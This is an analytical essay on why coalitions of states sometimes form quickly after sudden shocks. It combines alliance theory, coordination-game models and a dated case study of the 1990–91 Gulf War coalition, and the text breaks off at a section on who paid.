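# Fast coalitions after sudden shocks: the Gulf War, Ukraine, NATO's Nordic enlargement and the case of AI

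## What is a coalition, and how can the speed of its formation be measured?

In international politics, a coalition is a group of states that act together against a particular threat, with or without a treaty. Its members may send troops, pay for other countries' troops, ship weapons or cut off trade. Examples include the powers that defeated Germany in the two world wars and the states that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

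Governments usually take years to build a coalition. Britain and France watched Germany rearm through most of the 1930s before they moved firmly against it. Parent and Rosato's *Balancing in Neorealism* (2015) finds that over the past two centuries great powers have typically avoided alliances and have answered their rivals by arming and by copying their military advances. A few coalitions, however, have come together within weeks or months. One formed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and another after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The invasion of Ukraine also led Finland and Sweden to give up long-standing policies of military non-alignment and apply to join NATO, the alliance of North American and European states. Why those governments moved so quickly now matters in practice, because one country might pull far ahead of the rest through artificial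 intelligence, and the others would then have to decide whether and how soon to combine against it.

### Coalitions, alliances and the choice of sides

An alliance is a lasting formal commitment between states to support one another in war. NATO, founded in 1949, is the standard example. Weitsman (2010), in *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare*, contrasts alliances with coalitions, which she describes as ad hoc understandings that states make for one mission and dissolve when it ends. Her main example is the group of states that fought Iraq in 1991. Allies normally sign their pact in peacetime and expect it to outlast any single crisis. Weitsman defines alliances broadly, including informal agreements and promises as weak as benevolent neutrality. She also admits that the line has blurred, since the United States has built its recent coalitions largely from its own allies while bypassing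 NATO's decision procedures. Such coalitions build on existing ties, which complicates any claim about how fast they formed.

Two other terms describe how a state chooses sides. Balancing means joining others against the state that seems most powerful or most threatening, as France and Russia did when they allied against Germany in the 1890s. Bandwagoning means siding with the powerful or threatening state instead, as Italy did when it joined Germany's war on France in 1940.

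The political scientist Stephen Walt holds that balancing is much the more common of the two. In *The Origins of Alliance*, Walt (1987) argued that states combine against the most threatening power, rather than the strongest, as earlier theorists had said. Under this balance-of-threat theory, how threatening a state is depends on its overall power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. Figures in Walt (1988), *Testing theories of alliance formation*, show why he thought power alone could not explain which alliances states formed. In 1950 the United States produced roughly 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent. If Western European states had simply opposed the strongest country, they would have sided with the Soviet Union. They sided with the United States because the Soviet Union was close by and looked aggressive.

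Perceived intentions are probably the most important of the four for how quickly a coalition forms, because a government can revise its opinion of a neighbour's aims overnight, whereas geography does not change and industries and armies take years to build.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that Walt treats bandwagoning as giving in to a threat, which is closer to capitulation. Schweller argues that states balance to protect what they have and usually bandwagon to gain something they want, so a state may join the stronger side without being threatened. Similarly, one member of a coalition against an aggressor may join out of fear, while another joins because it expects to finish on the winning side or to collect a side payment, meaning money, debt relief, arms or some other favour in return for joining. We cannot infer these motives from a list of members. Walt, however,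 concluded that foreign aid by itself is not a powerful cause of alignment, so we should not assume that an organiser can simply buy a coalition.

### Why coalitions are usually slow

Much of the delay comes from governments hoping that another state will confront the threat for them. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this buck-passing and cite an example from 1936, when German troops entered the Rhineland and the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Doubt about the threat also holds governments back, since few will take on the burden of opposing a state whose aims may turn out to be limited. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a review of Edelstein's book *Over the Horizon*, reports his argument that American judgements of Soviet intentions best explain when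 the United States turned to containment. Trade with the threatening state plausibly slows governments too, because ending it hurts companies and consumers immediately, while the danger is still in the future. Finally, leaders may see the threat clearly but fail to win support at home. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, calls it underbalancing when states miss a dangerous threat, ignore it or respond weakly, and he expects it most often in fragmented states where domestic politics constrains leaders.

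These causes are hard to tell apart in practice, as the 1930s show. The political scientist Robert Kaufman, whose argument Schweller reviews, blames democratic politics, arguing that elected governments appeased Hitler despite ample warning. Walt replies that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after Germany occupied Prague in March 1939. Christensen and Snyder point instead to leaders' belief that defenders had the military advantage, which made it seem safe to leave an ally to fight alone because it could hold out for a while.

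The dispute matters for any argument about sudden events. If doubt held the democracies back, one unmistakable act should have ended the delay. If they were waiting for others to take on the burden, or could not persuade their own voters, much of the delay would have remained even once they were certain of the threat. The events of 1939 support Walt only in part. Britain and France had little doubt about Germany by then, but their negotiations that year with the Soviet Union, the partner they most needed, ended without an agreement. The episode comes up in Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XII-7*, a set of reviews of Paul Poast's book on alliance negotiations.

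### Timing a coalition

Measuring how quickly a coalition forms requires a start date and an end date. The natural start is the shock, a dated event that changes many governments' assessment of a threat. Even an invasion that intelligence services predicted for months can be a shock, because governments may still change their assessment when it begins.

A coalition's formation has two sensible end dates, commitment and effect. Time to commitment is the number of days from the shock to a public undertaking that places a real burden on the members, such as a vote to send troops or a binding ban on imports. A speech of condemnation places almost no burden on them and does not count. Time to effect is the number of days from the shock until the troops, money, weapons, sanctions or treaty guarantees are in force. Effect can come long after commitment. Some member states promise the United Nations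 that they will deploy peacekeeping units within 60 days of a request, but deployment requires moving a formed unit across continents and coordinating national authorities, headquarters and the mission in the field.

Research on peacekeeping also offers a useful way to measure speed. *Only as fast as its troop contributors* (Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman, 2021) covers 28 UN missions that began between 1991 and 2015. Its clock starts when the Security Council establishes a mission and stops separately for every 100 soldiers that a country delivers. The median wait ranged from one month, for a mission in Somalia, to more than a year, for one in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Egypt's contribution to the mission in Sudan shows how much the measured speed depends on the number of soldiers required. Egypt had nine soldiers there after three months, 98 after five and 173 in the sixth month,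 and it sent another 459 in the seventh. It therefore took three months to send anybody, six to reach the study's threshold of 100 and seven to send a sizeable force.

The researchers also found that, other things being equal, the median wait rises from four months to six where the law requires parliament to approve deployments abroad. Trade with the country that received the peacekeepers had no clear effect, but this leaves open whether trade with an aggressor slows a coalition. Pledges of troops to the UN are confidential, so the researchers could measure time to effect but not time to commitment.

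The measured speed of a coalition's formation can depend on which dates are chosen. Suppose a large state masses troops on a small neighbour's border on 1 January and seizes the neighbour's main port on 1 March. On 15 March, five other states vote to send soldiers. The first soldiers land on 1 May, and the full force is in place on 1 December.

| Start of the count | Vote to send soldiers (15 March) | First soldiers land (1 May) | Full force in place (1 December) |
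|---|---|---|---|
| Troops mass on the border (1 January) | 73 days | 120 days | 334 days |
| Port seized (1 March) | 14 days | 61 days | 275 days |

An admirer of this coalition can report 14 days and a critic 334, and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic.

The right starting date depends on when governments changed their minds. If ministers thought the massed troops were a bluff, the shock was the seizure of the port. If their intelligence services had already convinced them otherwise in January, counting from March makes the coalition look two months faster than it was. An analyst who looks for whatever happened just before governments acted will always find something, and every coalition will then seem fast. It is safer to date the shock using evidence other than the coalition's formation, such as earlier official assessments, and to give both counts where the date is disputed.

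The end date needs the same care, because members do not all move together. For a force that has to hold a border, it should be the date when enough soldiers have arrived to do so, rather than the date of the first landing. For a treaty that every member must ratify, it is the date of the last ratification. A single holdout, a state that delays its required consent to get something in return, can therefore add months to the count while everyone else is ready.

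Neither measure includes the work that governments did before the shock. Suppose that the five states had spent two years training together and storing fuel nearby. Their 61 days would then measure how fast they carried out an existing plan, and states without a plan could not expect to match them. Lundgren and colleagues faced a similar problem and excluded soldiers who were already in the country under an earlier mission and "deployed" by an administrative decision. Doing the same for coalitions would be a mistake, because the preparation may explain the speed. Adding the two years to the 61 days would also be a mistake, because the states did not spend those years on this particular crisis. A separate inventory should list the commands, war plans, bases, stockpiles and draft laws that existed on the day of the shock, with the date on which each began.

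Alliances supply much of that inventory. They give their members joint planning and agreed ways of taking decisions, although Weitsman argues that procedures which keep allies content in peacetime can be too cumbersome for war. Prior organisation therefore belongs in the inventory as a possible cause of speed, and whether it helped has to be checked case by case. Prior organisation is also likely to be more common in recent cases. In the roundtable on Poast's book, Kim cites research on alliances between 1815 and 2003 which found that standing alliances, formed for general deterrence, have become more common relative to those formed in reaction to a specific crisis.

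### What three cases can and cannot establish

The Gulf War, the support for Ukraine and NATO's Nordic enlargement are not enough to estimate how often shocks produce fast coalitions. That rate is the number of shocks that led to a fast coalition divided by the number of all comparable shocks. The three cases supply part of the first number but not the second. Even if a shock had preceded every fast coalition in history, most shocks could still have led to no coalition at all.

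Scholars of alliances have run into this selection problem before. Schweller argues that Walt examined only states facing a significant external threat, which made him more likely to find balancing and left out states that joined a side for gain. Poast also looked for negotiations that failed, and these make up half of his sample of alliance talks between 1815 and 1945. A list of signed treaties would have left them all out.

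The three cases are also not fully independent of one another. Two followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the United States and its NATO allies were central to all three. Anything the cases have in common may therefore reflect the habits of one group of countries.

The three cases can still rule out supposed requirements for forming a coalition quickly. If even one of the coalitions formed quickly without a prior treaty among its members, then speed does not require a prior treaty. The same test applies to any other supposed requirement, including a shock. The cases also left a dated record of who promised what and when the help arrived, so we can check whether a government moved because of the shock or had begun to move before it.

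## Why would a sudden, visible event make states act together sooner?

A government that fears a neighbour may still do nothing, because it does not know whether others would act with it. A sudden, visible event can change that by showing each government that the others have seen the same thing, cutting short a period in which only some know of the danger, giving them all the same line to defend, or forcing the problem onto the agenda at home. Most of the research on these effects concerns investment, share prices, bargaining and disasters rather than alliances, so each application to coalitions is an analogy that could fail.

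### A joining game

Suppose several governments must each decide, without seeing the others' choices, whether to join a coalition against a threatening state. A government that joins gains b if enough others join, because the coalition then succeeds. If too few join, it loses c, because it has angered a dangerous neighbour and given up trade for nothing. A government that stays out gains and loses nothing. If a government thinks the chance that enough others will join is p, its average gain from joining is p × b − (1 − p) × c, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(b + c). With b = 2 and c = 3, a government joins only if it thinks that chance is above 60 percent.

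Players in such a game can get stuck in a bad outcome. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) gives an example in which two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. Each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is friendly, that player gets nothing and the other gets 40. Being friendly is the better choice only when the chance that the other will be friendly is above two-thirds. Two players who expect aggression will therefore both be aggressive, and neither can do better by changing alone. Governments that would all gain from a coalition can likewise go without one for years because each correctly expects the others to stay out.

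Private worry does little to break this deadlock. Morris and Shin (2000) explain why in *Global Games*, using a game from the economists Carlsson and van Damme. Each of two investors earns θ if both invest, θ − 1 if it invests alone, and nothing if it stays out. This is the joining game with b = θ and c = 1 − θ, so the threshold is 1 − θ. If θ is between 0 and 1 and both investors know it exactly, they may both invest or both stay out. If each has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, it invests only when that estimate is above one half.

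If θ = 0.4, each investor again needs a 60 percent chance that the other will invest. They would profit from investing together, and each has good private evidence of this, yet neither invests. If they planned to invest whenever their estimates reached 0.4, an investor with exactly that estimate would see only a 50 percent chance that the other's was as high. It would therefore require a higher estimate before investing, and so would the other.

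Unlike private evidence, a public event lets each government know that the others have seen it too. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give the example of residents who each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the curtains. They all know about it, but none knows that the others do. If they had been standing together in the courtyard, they would have seen one another watching. Morris and Shin use similar reasoning to explain why markets react strongly when a central banker repeats something that is already well known. Traders learn little about the economy from the statement, but each learns what the others have just heard.

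As a made-up example, suppose ten governments fear the same neighbour, and each puts the chance of enough others joining at 40 percent, which is too low for any of them to join. Secret intelligence may make each government more fearful without changing its estimate much, since none knows what the others have learned. If the neighbour then invades a small state in full view and every estimate rises to 70 percent, all ten become willing to join at once.

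Experiments suggest that ordinary people reason in roughly this way. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, participants could work alone for a certain profit or choose to work with a partner for a larger one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. In one version, they played a butcher and a baker deciding whether to make hot dogs and buns. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, only about 10 percent of those with private knowledge of the day's price chose to work with their partner, compared with just under half of those who also knew something about what their partner knew. The share was higher still when a loudspeaker had announced the price to everyone.

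De Freitas and colleagues tested the inference behind such choices. They showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who see a coffee spill, and asked whether one guard would be justified in holding a belief about the other's beliefs nested 18 layers deep. The share who thought so was 89.5 percent when the guards stood in plain view of each other and 17.5 percent when each was hidden. This is weak evidence about cabinets, which can communicate through diplomats or by telephone. A summit or a public vote can also create common knowledge, but someone has to call it first.

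The joining game's largest omission is buck-passing, the temptation to leave the effort to others, which Christensen and Snyder described. In the game, an outsider gets nothing from a successful coalition, but the defeat of an aggressor usually makes outsiders safer too. If a state that stays out gains f when the coalition succeeds, it joins only when p is greater than c/(b − f + c). With b = 2, c = 3 and f = 1, the threshold rises from 60 to 75 percent. With f = 2 it reaches 100 percent, and the state never joins, however sure it is of the others. A public event cannot solve that problem, and it makes it worse where f is greater than b, because growing confidence that others will act is then a reason to stay out. The game therefore fits best where members receive something that outsiders do not, such as protection or the favour of a powerful organiser.

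### Why the same change can matter more when it comes suddenly

Morris and Yildiz (2019), in *Crises*, offer an explanation of why a sudden shock would do more than a slow deterioration, even when everybody can watch both. In their model, a large population of players decides whether to invest, and each player's return has one part shared by everyone and one part specific to that player. Morris and Yildiz assume that very large changes are much more likely to come from the shared part. A player hit by an unusually large change therefore concludes that it has hit everybody, but cannot tell whether it has been hit more or less than the others. As a result, it treats every share of the others investing, from none to all, as about equally likely.

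Morris and Yildiz compare two paths on which the common return falls from 0.5 to 0.35. In the joining game, this corresponds to the threshold rising from 50 to 65 percent. If the return falls gradually, nearly everyone keeps investing because everyone expects the others to do the same. If it falls in one step, investment drops almost to zero and stays there.

The model is symmetric, so a sudden improvement in the case for joining can set off a coalition where a gradual improvement would have left every state waiting. But a government that thinks every share of joiners is equally likely will put the chance that at least half join at 50 percent, and it will join only if its threshold is below that. With b = 2 and c = 3, the threshold is 60 percent, so the government would stay out even after a very large shock unless the event also changed the payoffs. An invasion might change them by showing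 how much states could lose by leaving the aggressor alone. If it raised b from 2 to 4, the threshold would fall to 3/7, or about 43 percent, and the government would join.

### Waiting for others to notice

Governments also learn of a danger at different times. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) studies a similar problem among professional investors who know that share prices are too high. The investors together have enough money to end the bubble, yet it can last a long time.

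The model starts at a random and unobserved date, when the price rises above what the shares are worth. Investors then find out one after another, at an even rate over a fixed period, and none knows whether it learned early or late. The bubble bursts when a certain proportion of them have sold, or after a set maximum time if that never happens. Until then, anyone still holding shares earns more than the ordinary rate of interest. An investor sells when the chance of a crash in the next instant, multiplied by the fraction of the price that would be lost, equals that extra return.

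Abreu and Brunnermeier prove that the model has a single equilibrium. In it, every investor except a few who learn of the bubble very early waits the same length of time after learning of it and then sells. The crash comes once the required share of investors have learned of the bubble and the waiting time has then passed. The bubble grows larger before it bursts if awareness spreads more slowly, if more investors must sell, or if holding on is more profitable. If awareness spreads slowly enough, the investors never burst the bubble, and it lasts until the outside limit.

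The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose that governments learn of a threatening state at an even rate over 24 months, that half of them must move for a coalition to work, and that each moves three months after learning of the threat. Half of them know by month 12, and the last of that half moves three months later, so the coalition acts at 24 × ½ + 3 = month 15. At month 12, however, the governments that know of the threat do not yet know that half of all governments know. By Abreu and Brunnermeier's calculation, they would not all know this until month 24.

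Suppose the threatening state invades somebody in month 4, when only 17 percent of the governments (4/24) are already aware of the threat. If the invasion convinces all the others that day, the coalition can act at once, 11 months sooner than it otherwise would. If every government still needs three months to prepare, the coalition acts in month 7, eight months sooner. But an event that only signaled to the already aware governments that they should move together would fail in month 4, because 17 percent is far short of half. Such a signal could work only from month 12, and would then bring action forward by three months at most. Nearly all the gain in the example comes from convincing governments that had not yet noticed or believed in the threat.

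Abreu and Brunnermeier also examined events that reveal nothing about an asset's value and serve only as signals. Unexpected events can trigger simultaneous selling, but dates that everybody knows in advance have no effect because investors have already taken them into account. If too few investors respond to an event, the bubble survives, and those who sold buy their shares back because they have learned that fewer people knew about the bubble than they had hoped. The failed attempt strengthens the bubble for a while. Similarly, a weak response to a first act of aggression might make each government more confident that the others will not fight.

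The analogy is imperfect because governments and investors have different reasons to wait. Investors delay because they profit from the bubble and want to leave just before everyone else does. Governments may profit from trade with a threatening state while they wait, but they rarely gain by acting slightly before others, and many would rather act slightly after them. The three-month wait in the illustration is therefore an assumption, whereas Abreu and Brunnermeier derive the wait in their model from investors' incentives.

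### Borders as focal points

Almost anything could serve as a signal to act together, so people also have to agree on which signal counts. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that trade figures moved the stock market in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s traders ignored them and reacted to statements by Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The economist Thomas Schelling examined this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson explains that when a game has several stable outcomes, anything in its setting or history that draws the players' attention to one of them can lead them to expect it and therefore choose it. Such an outcome is called a focal point.

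Schelling applied the idea to war in *Arms and Influence*, from which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts. He asked why the armies of the Second World War used no gas, when they might have agreed to use a little, or to use it only on soldiers. He answered that enemies who can barely communicate need a rule both will recognise, and that "no gas" is the only one that avoids the question of how much to allow. He put national borders in the same class, calling them "unique entities." In the Korean War the United States did not bomb across the Yalu, which was both a river and the border with China.

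A crossed border can help a coalition for the same reason. Governments that want to stop an expanding power could react to its hundredth new warship or its two-hundredth, and each would probably choose a different moment. When an army crosses a border, as Iraq's did in 1990 and Russia's in 2022, they do not have to agree on how much expansion is too much. They can also make a common demand that the army go back behind the border. The crossing is also evidence of the aggressor's aims. Schelling observed that breaking a rule reveals more about a state's intent than other hostile acts do, because others can see it as a refusal to accept any rules.

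States seem to value lines that everyone already knows. In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) examined the new international borders that resulted from secession, partition and force in the twentieth century. They found that states usually reused old administrative frontiers, which solved an immediate bargaining problem and a longer-term coordination problem. But this research and Schelling's concern how rivals settle on limits. We can only infer from it that a broken limit brings third countries together, and that inference doesn't predict how many will join or what losses they will accept.

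### Attention at home

In the games, each government is a single decision-maker with nothing else to do. In practice, a foreign danger competes with budgets, strikes and elections for ministers' time. Public policy researchers use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that evidence of a problem seldom gets it onto the agenda without such a push, and that major policy changes often come in short periods when conditions favour them.

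Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill was easy to see, and public outrage over it ended a fourteen-year deadlock in the US Congress over oil-spill legislation. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less visible effects, in a field that was already polarised, and it led to less concrete change. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a survey of this research, also stresses that the effects of focusing events vary over time and across policy areas.

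An invasion may give a coalition's ministers a few weeks in which their parliaments will pass measures that would have failed a month earlier. A government that already has a draft sanctions law or a deployment plan can use those weeks, but one that still has to design the measure may find that attention fades before it finishes. Birkland's cases may overstate how readily attention leads to action against a hostile state, because governments responding to an oil spill don't have to fear retaliation.

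### Five properties of an event

People often call an event a shock without saying which of its features matters, and it helps to separate five. An event is sudden if it unfolds over hours or days, and visible if governments see it and know that others see it. It is attributable if they can confidently identify who caused it, and violent if it kills people or destroys property. It is hard to reverse if whoever caused it could not easily undo it, or would not.

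The table shows which properties each mechanism requires for building a coalition against another state. The entries follow from the logic of the mechanisms, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Mechanism | Sudden | Visible | Attributable | Violent | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining game | Helps | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Can help or hurt |
| Staggered awareness | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Can shorten the wait |
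| Focal point | Not needed if the step is distinct | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Focusing event | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Usually, as a form of harm | Helps |

Visibility is the only property that every mechanism requires. If ten governments each discover a cyberattack in their own networks and keep it secret, none of them knows that the others were attacked too. Attribution matters when states have to agree on an opponent. An earthquake can fill the news for weeks without giving states anyone to oppose, and sabotage by an unknown attacker may not either.

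Violence matters less than whether the event is public, attributable and across a recognised line. A state could annex a territory without firing a shot and still meet all three conditions. Violence mainly adds attention at home, along with some evidence of how far the aggressor will go.

The effect of irreversibility is harder to predict. A government that believes an occupying army will leave on its own has a good reason to wait, and a permanent seizure removes that reason. Permanence may also keep the problem on the agenda after the first news has faded. But if the seizure looks impossible to undo, joining a coalition to undo it seems pointless, and b falls.

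### Shocks that frighten states into accommodation

A sudden attack can also persuade governments to make terms with the attacker, because it shows all of them at once what happens to states that resist. When governments all know that the others are afraid, a coalition can break up as quickly as one can form from common knowledge of resolve. In the joining game, an attack that reveals unexpected military strength raises c. If c goes from 3 to 6 while b stays at 2, the threshold rises from 60 to 75 percent. Each government can see that its neighbours are frightened too, so it may expect fewer to join just as it needs more to. The sudden drop in Morris and Yildiz's comparison works in this way.

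Italy bandwagoned with Germany in 1940, within weeks of the German breakthrough in France, which was sudden, visible, attributable and violent. Italy may have acted more from hope of gain than from fear, but either motive keeps a state out of the opposing coalition. Walt found that states balance more often than they bandwagon, but his finding concerns alignments in general and does not show what states do in the first days after a shock.

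The outcome probably depends a good deal on whether a strong state commits early. Myerson counts coordinating people's expectations among the basic functions of political leadership, and an organiser that sends troops also changes the payoffs. With b = 2 and c = 6, a frightened government that puts the chance of enough others joining at 40 percent stays out, because the threshold is 75 percent. If the organiser's protection cuts c to 1, the threshold falls to 33 percent and the government joins, even though it is no more optimistic about the others. The protection has to arrive early, because each neighbour that makes its own terms with the aggressor leaves one fewer state to recruit.

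## How did the Gulf War coalition form in under six months?

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and overran it within about a day. Iraq had run up heavy debts in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Kuwait refused to forgive what Iraq owed it. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, also accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil by pumping more than OPEC, the exporters' cartel, allowed. An older Iraqi claim that Kuwait was rightfully part of Iraq underlay both disputes.

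The coalition's formation should be counted from 2 August, when the Iraqi army crossed the border, because officials in Washington changed their assessment only then. Iraqi troops had begun to gather near the border in late July, but according to Freedman, in *The International Politics of the Gulf War*, Washington accepted assurances from other Arab states that the mobilisation was largely a bluff.

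### From the invasion to the air war

Within 24 hours of the invasion, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 660, which called on Iraq to withdraw immediately and unconditionally. On 6 August it imposed severe economic sanctions in Resolution 661. On the strictest reading, the coalition took four days to commit, because sanctions also cost the states that observe them.

Freedman gives two reasons for this quick response. First, the Emir of Kuwait and other leading members of the ruling family escaped to Saudi Arabia. If Iraq had captured them and forced them to accept its "protection", other governments might have reacted more mildly. Second, governments expected Iraq to go after Kuwait's wealth abroad, so Washington and London had to freeze Kuwaiti assets urgently. Both helped the Council treat the invasion as a breach of the peace under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the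 Council to order sanctions and authorise force.

On 6 August King Fahd agreed to admit foreign troops to Saudi Arabia, after the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, flew to Jeddah to ask him. The first US units set out the next day. Freedman regards this decision as indispensable, because nobody could have liberated Kuwait by force without Saudi territory. In his account, the Saudis had reason to agree even if they did not expect Iraq to attack them, because Iraqi control of Kuwait would have left them at a disadvantage anyway. On 10 August an Arab League summit in Cairo voted to send Arab troops to Saudi Arabia as well, although only 12 of the League's 21 members supported the motion.

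For the next two months the coalition's leaders described the deployment as defensive and waited to see whether sanctions would work. They did not seriously consider an offensive until well into October. Freedman says they gave up on sanctions because the Iraqis were dismantling Kuwait's infrastructure and society so quickly, not because they had come to doubt that sanctions could work. President George H. W. Bush ordered another 200,000 troops to the Gulf on 8 November. On 29 November the Security Council authorised "all necessary means" in Resolution 678 and gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait. China abstained, and Cuba and Yemen voted against.

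| Event | Date | Days since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Council calls for withdrawal (Resolution 660) | 2 August 1990 | 0 |
| Council imposes sanctions (661); Saudi Arabia admits US troops | 6 August | 4 |
| First US units set out | 7 August | 5 |
| Arab League votes to send troops | 10 August | 8 |
| Bush orders reinforcements for an offensive | 8 November | 98 |
| Council authorises force (678) | 29 November | 119 |
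| Air war begins | 17 January 1991 | 168 |
| Last day of fighting | 27 February | 209 |

The coalition therefore formed in two stages. Its members agreed to defend Saudi Arabia and punish Iraq in about a week, but they took almost four months to agree to expel Iraq by force. Bennett, Lepgold and Unger's *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (1994) points out a similar gap in the United States, where Bush had said by late August that the conquest of Kuwait would not stand but needed months to assemble the forces to reverse it. "Under six months" is the time from the invasion to the first air raids. The Iraqi army left Kuwait nearly seven months after it had entered.

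### The build-up of troops

The Navy Department Library's *Allied Participation and Contributions* gives troop numbers from American newspapers and magazines for five dates. The table separates the soldiers who had to travel from those already in place.

| Date | Days since the invasion | United States | Saudi Arabia and Turkey | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 24 | 40,000 | 115,000 | 25,700 | 180,700 |
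| 18 September | 47 | 140,000 | 145,000 | 41,300 | 326,300 |
| 21 October | 80 | 200,000 | 140,000 | 66,200 | 406,200 |
| 12 November | 102 | 210,000 | 140,000 | 80,200 | 430,200 |
| 21 January | 172 | 450,000 | 145,000 | 126,200 | 721,200 |

The first total of 180,700 overstates how quickly the coalition formed, because almost two-thirds were Saudi soldiers in their own country or Turkish soldiers on Turkey's border with Iraq. After August these two groups grew very little, and the United States supplied about three-quarters of the total increase.

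The pace also fits the two stages of the coalition. Between 21 October and 12 November the total rose by only 24,000. In the next ten weeks, following Bush's order of 8 November, it rose by 291,000. Probably the force needed to defend Saudi Arabia was nearly complete by October and the rest waited for a political decision, since a shortage of ships and aircraft would not produce a pause followed by a surge.

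These numbers are rough. The table has exactly 45,000 Saudi troops on all five dates, which suggests that nobody updated the figure, and another list in the same appendix has 65,000. The naval figures show a similar build-up, from 78 ships (45 of them American) on 22 August to 179 in January.

### Counting the members

The coalition had 33 members, including the United States, by 1 February 1991, according to the Navy Department Library. Weitsman counts 38 countries, including the United States, that had contributed troops by the end of the operations, and almost 50 that helped in some capacity. *Buying Allies* (Henke 2019), a study of payments to coalition members, finds that 29 states besides the United States contributed ground troops. Popular accounts often put the total at 42.

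The totals differ because they cover different dates and use different thresholds for membership. The Navy's list includes Singapore, which sent a medical team, Japan, which sent money, and the Soviet Union, which had one destroyer on patrol. Only 13 countries on that list, along with the Afghan mujahideen, had committed combat forces. The coalition thus had between about a dozen and almost 50 members, depending on the count, and the larger totals reflect its political breadth more than its ability to fight. Turkey is hard to classify because coalition aircraft used its bases while its army stayed on its own side of the border.

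### How the organiser recruited them

The United States organised the coalition. Bush built it largely through personal diplomacy with leaders he already knew, and he deliberately sought members beyond the states on Iraq's borders. Weitsman concludes from research on the coalition that "threat alone is not enough" and that a powerful state's influence may be essential.

Bush did not strictly need the Security Council's permission to fight. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence, and Freedman argues that the coalition could have relied on it once the Council had recognised Kuwait's grievance. Bush went back to the Council because its approval would keep many governments on his side. It also helped him with Congress, where many members doubted that the United States would win or could pay. Henke found an account of this in the private papers of James Baker, the secretary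 of state, who recalled that the administration got around Congress politically by going to the UN, and economically by "doing the tin cup", his phrase for collecting money from allies.

Working through the Council gave the Soviet Union, a longtime partner of Iraq, a veto. Bush made sure that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, supported each step. Before each escalation, Gorbachev tried to persuade Saddam to back down, and when Saddam refused, Gorbachev let the next resolution pass. Freedman describes the main Soviet contribution as not causing difficulties, which mattered a great deal because of the veto. China had its own reason to go along: the crisis offered a way out of its isolation after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

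Arab and Muslim members also mattered because many Arabs associated an American army in the Middle East with Western colonialism. The Bush administration wanted as many of the region's governments in the coalition as possible, and it offered several of them side payments. Henke distinguishes deployment subsidies, which cover the cost of taking part, from political side deals, which are rewards unrelated to that cost, such as debt relief or a trade agreement. Most of the Gulf War payments she reports were political side deals.

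| State | What the United States wanted | Payment or offer, according to Henke |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Troops from a leading Arab state | $7.1 billion of debt forgiven; a $372 million loan from the International Monetary Fund; later, US lobbying of other creditors to forgive half of a $20 billion debt |
| Syria | Troops from a radical Arab state | About $2.2 billion; relief from some US sanctions |
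| Turkey | An end to Iraqi oil exports across its territory; use of its bases and airspace | $8.3 billion in aid, $8 billion in military equipment, free oil from Gulf states and new terms for its textile exports |
| Jordan | Quiet cooperation | About $1 billion |

The United States collected more than $16 billion of this money from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Germany and Japan to pass on to others. In the 2003 Iraq war, by contrast, it paid its partners from its own budget.

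The dates suggest that debt relief did not buy Egypt's membership of the coalition. The *Washington Post* reported on 9 August that President Hosni Mubarak was seeking an all-Arab force, and the Navy's table lists 5,000 Egyptian soldiers in the theatre by 26 August. On 1 September the *Post* reported that Bush would forgive the $7.1 billion debt (Bennett, Lepgold and Unger cite both reports). Egypt had therefore committed itself before the debt relief became public, although Bush may have promised it privately. The Egyptian contingent later grew to 35,000, so the money may have affected how much Egypt contributed rather than whether it joined. This fits Walt's view that aid by itself is a weak cause of alignment.

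States that refused to join could suffer for it. Yemen, which was on the Security Council in 1990, voted against Resolution 678, and the United States cut its aid soon afterwards. Paul (2001) reports in *The Gulf War* that Saudi Arabia expelled as many as a million Yemeni workers, which deprived Yemen of the wages they had sent home. Jordan also stayed out but received money. Henke explains that King Hussein might have faced an uprising if he had openly sided with the United States. The United States evidently distinguished between a government that could not join and one that publicly opposed it.

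Most governments in the region had to worry about their own citizens as well as Iraq. In *The Complexity of Alliance Formation*, Visser (2020) found that rulers had to manage internal dangers, such as unrest and economic trouble, in seven of eight cases, counting the smaller Gulf monarchies as one. Visser argues that Walt's balance-of-threat theory must include such dangers to explain who joined. Debt relief and cheap oil may therefore have served more to help rulers survive a decision they already favoured than to bribe them.

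### Who paid

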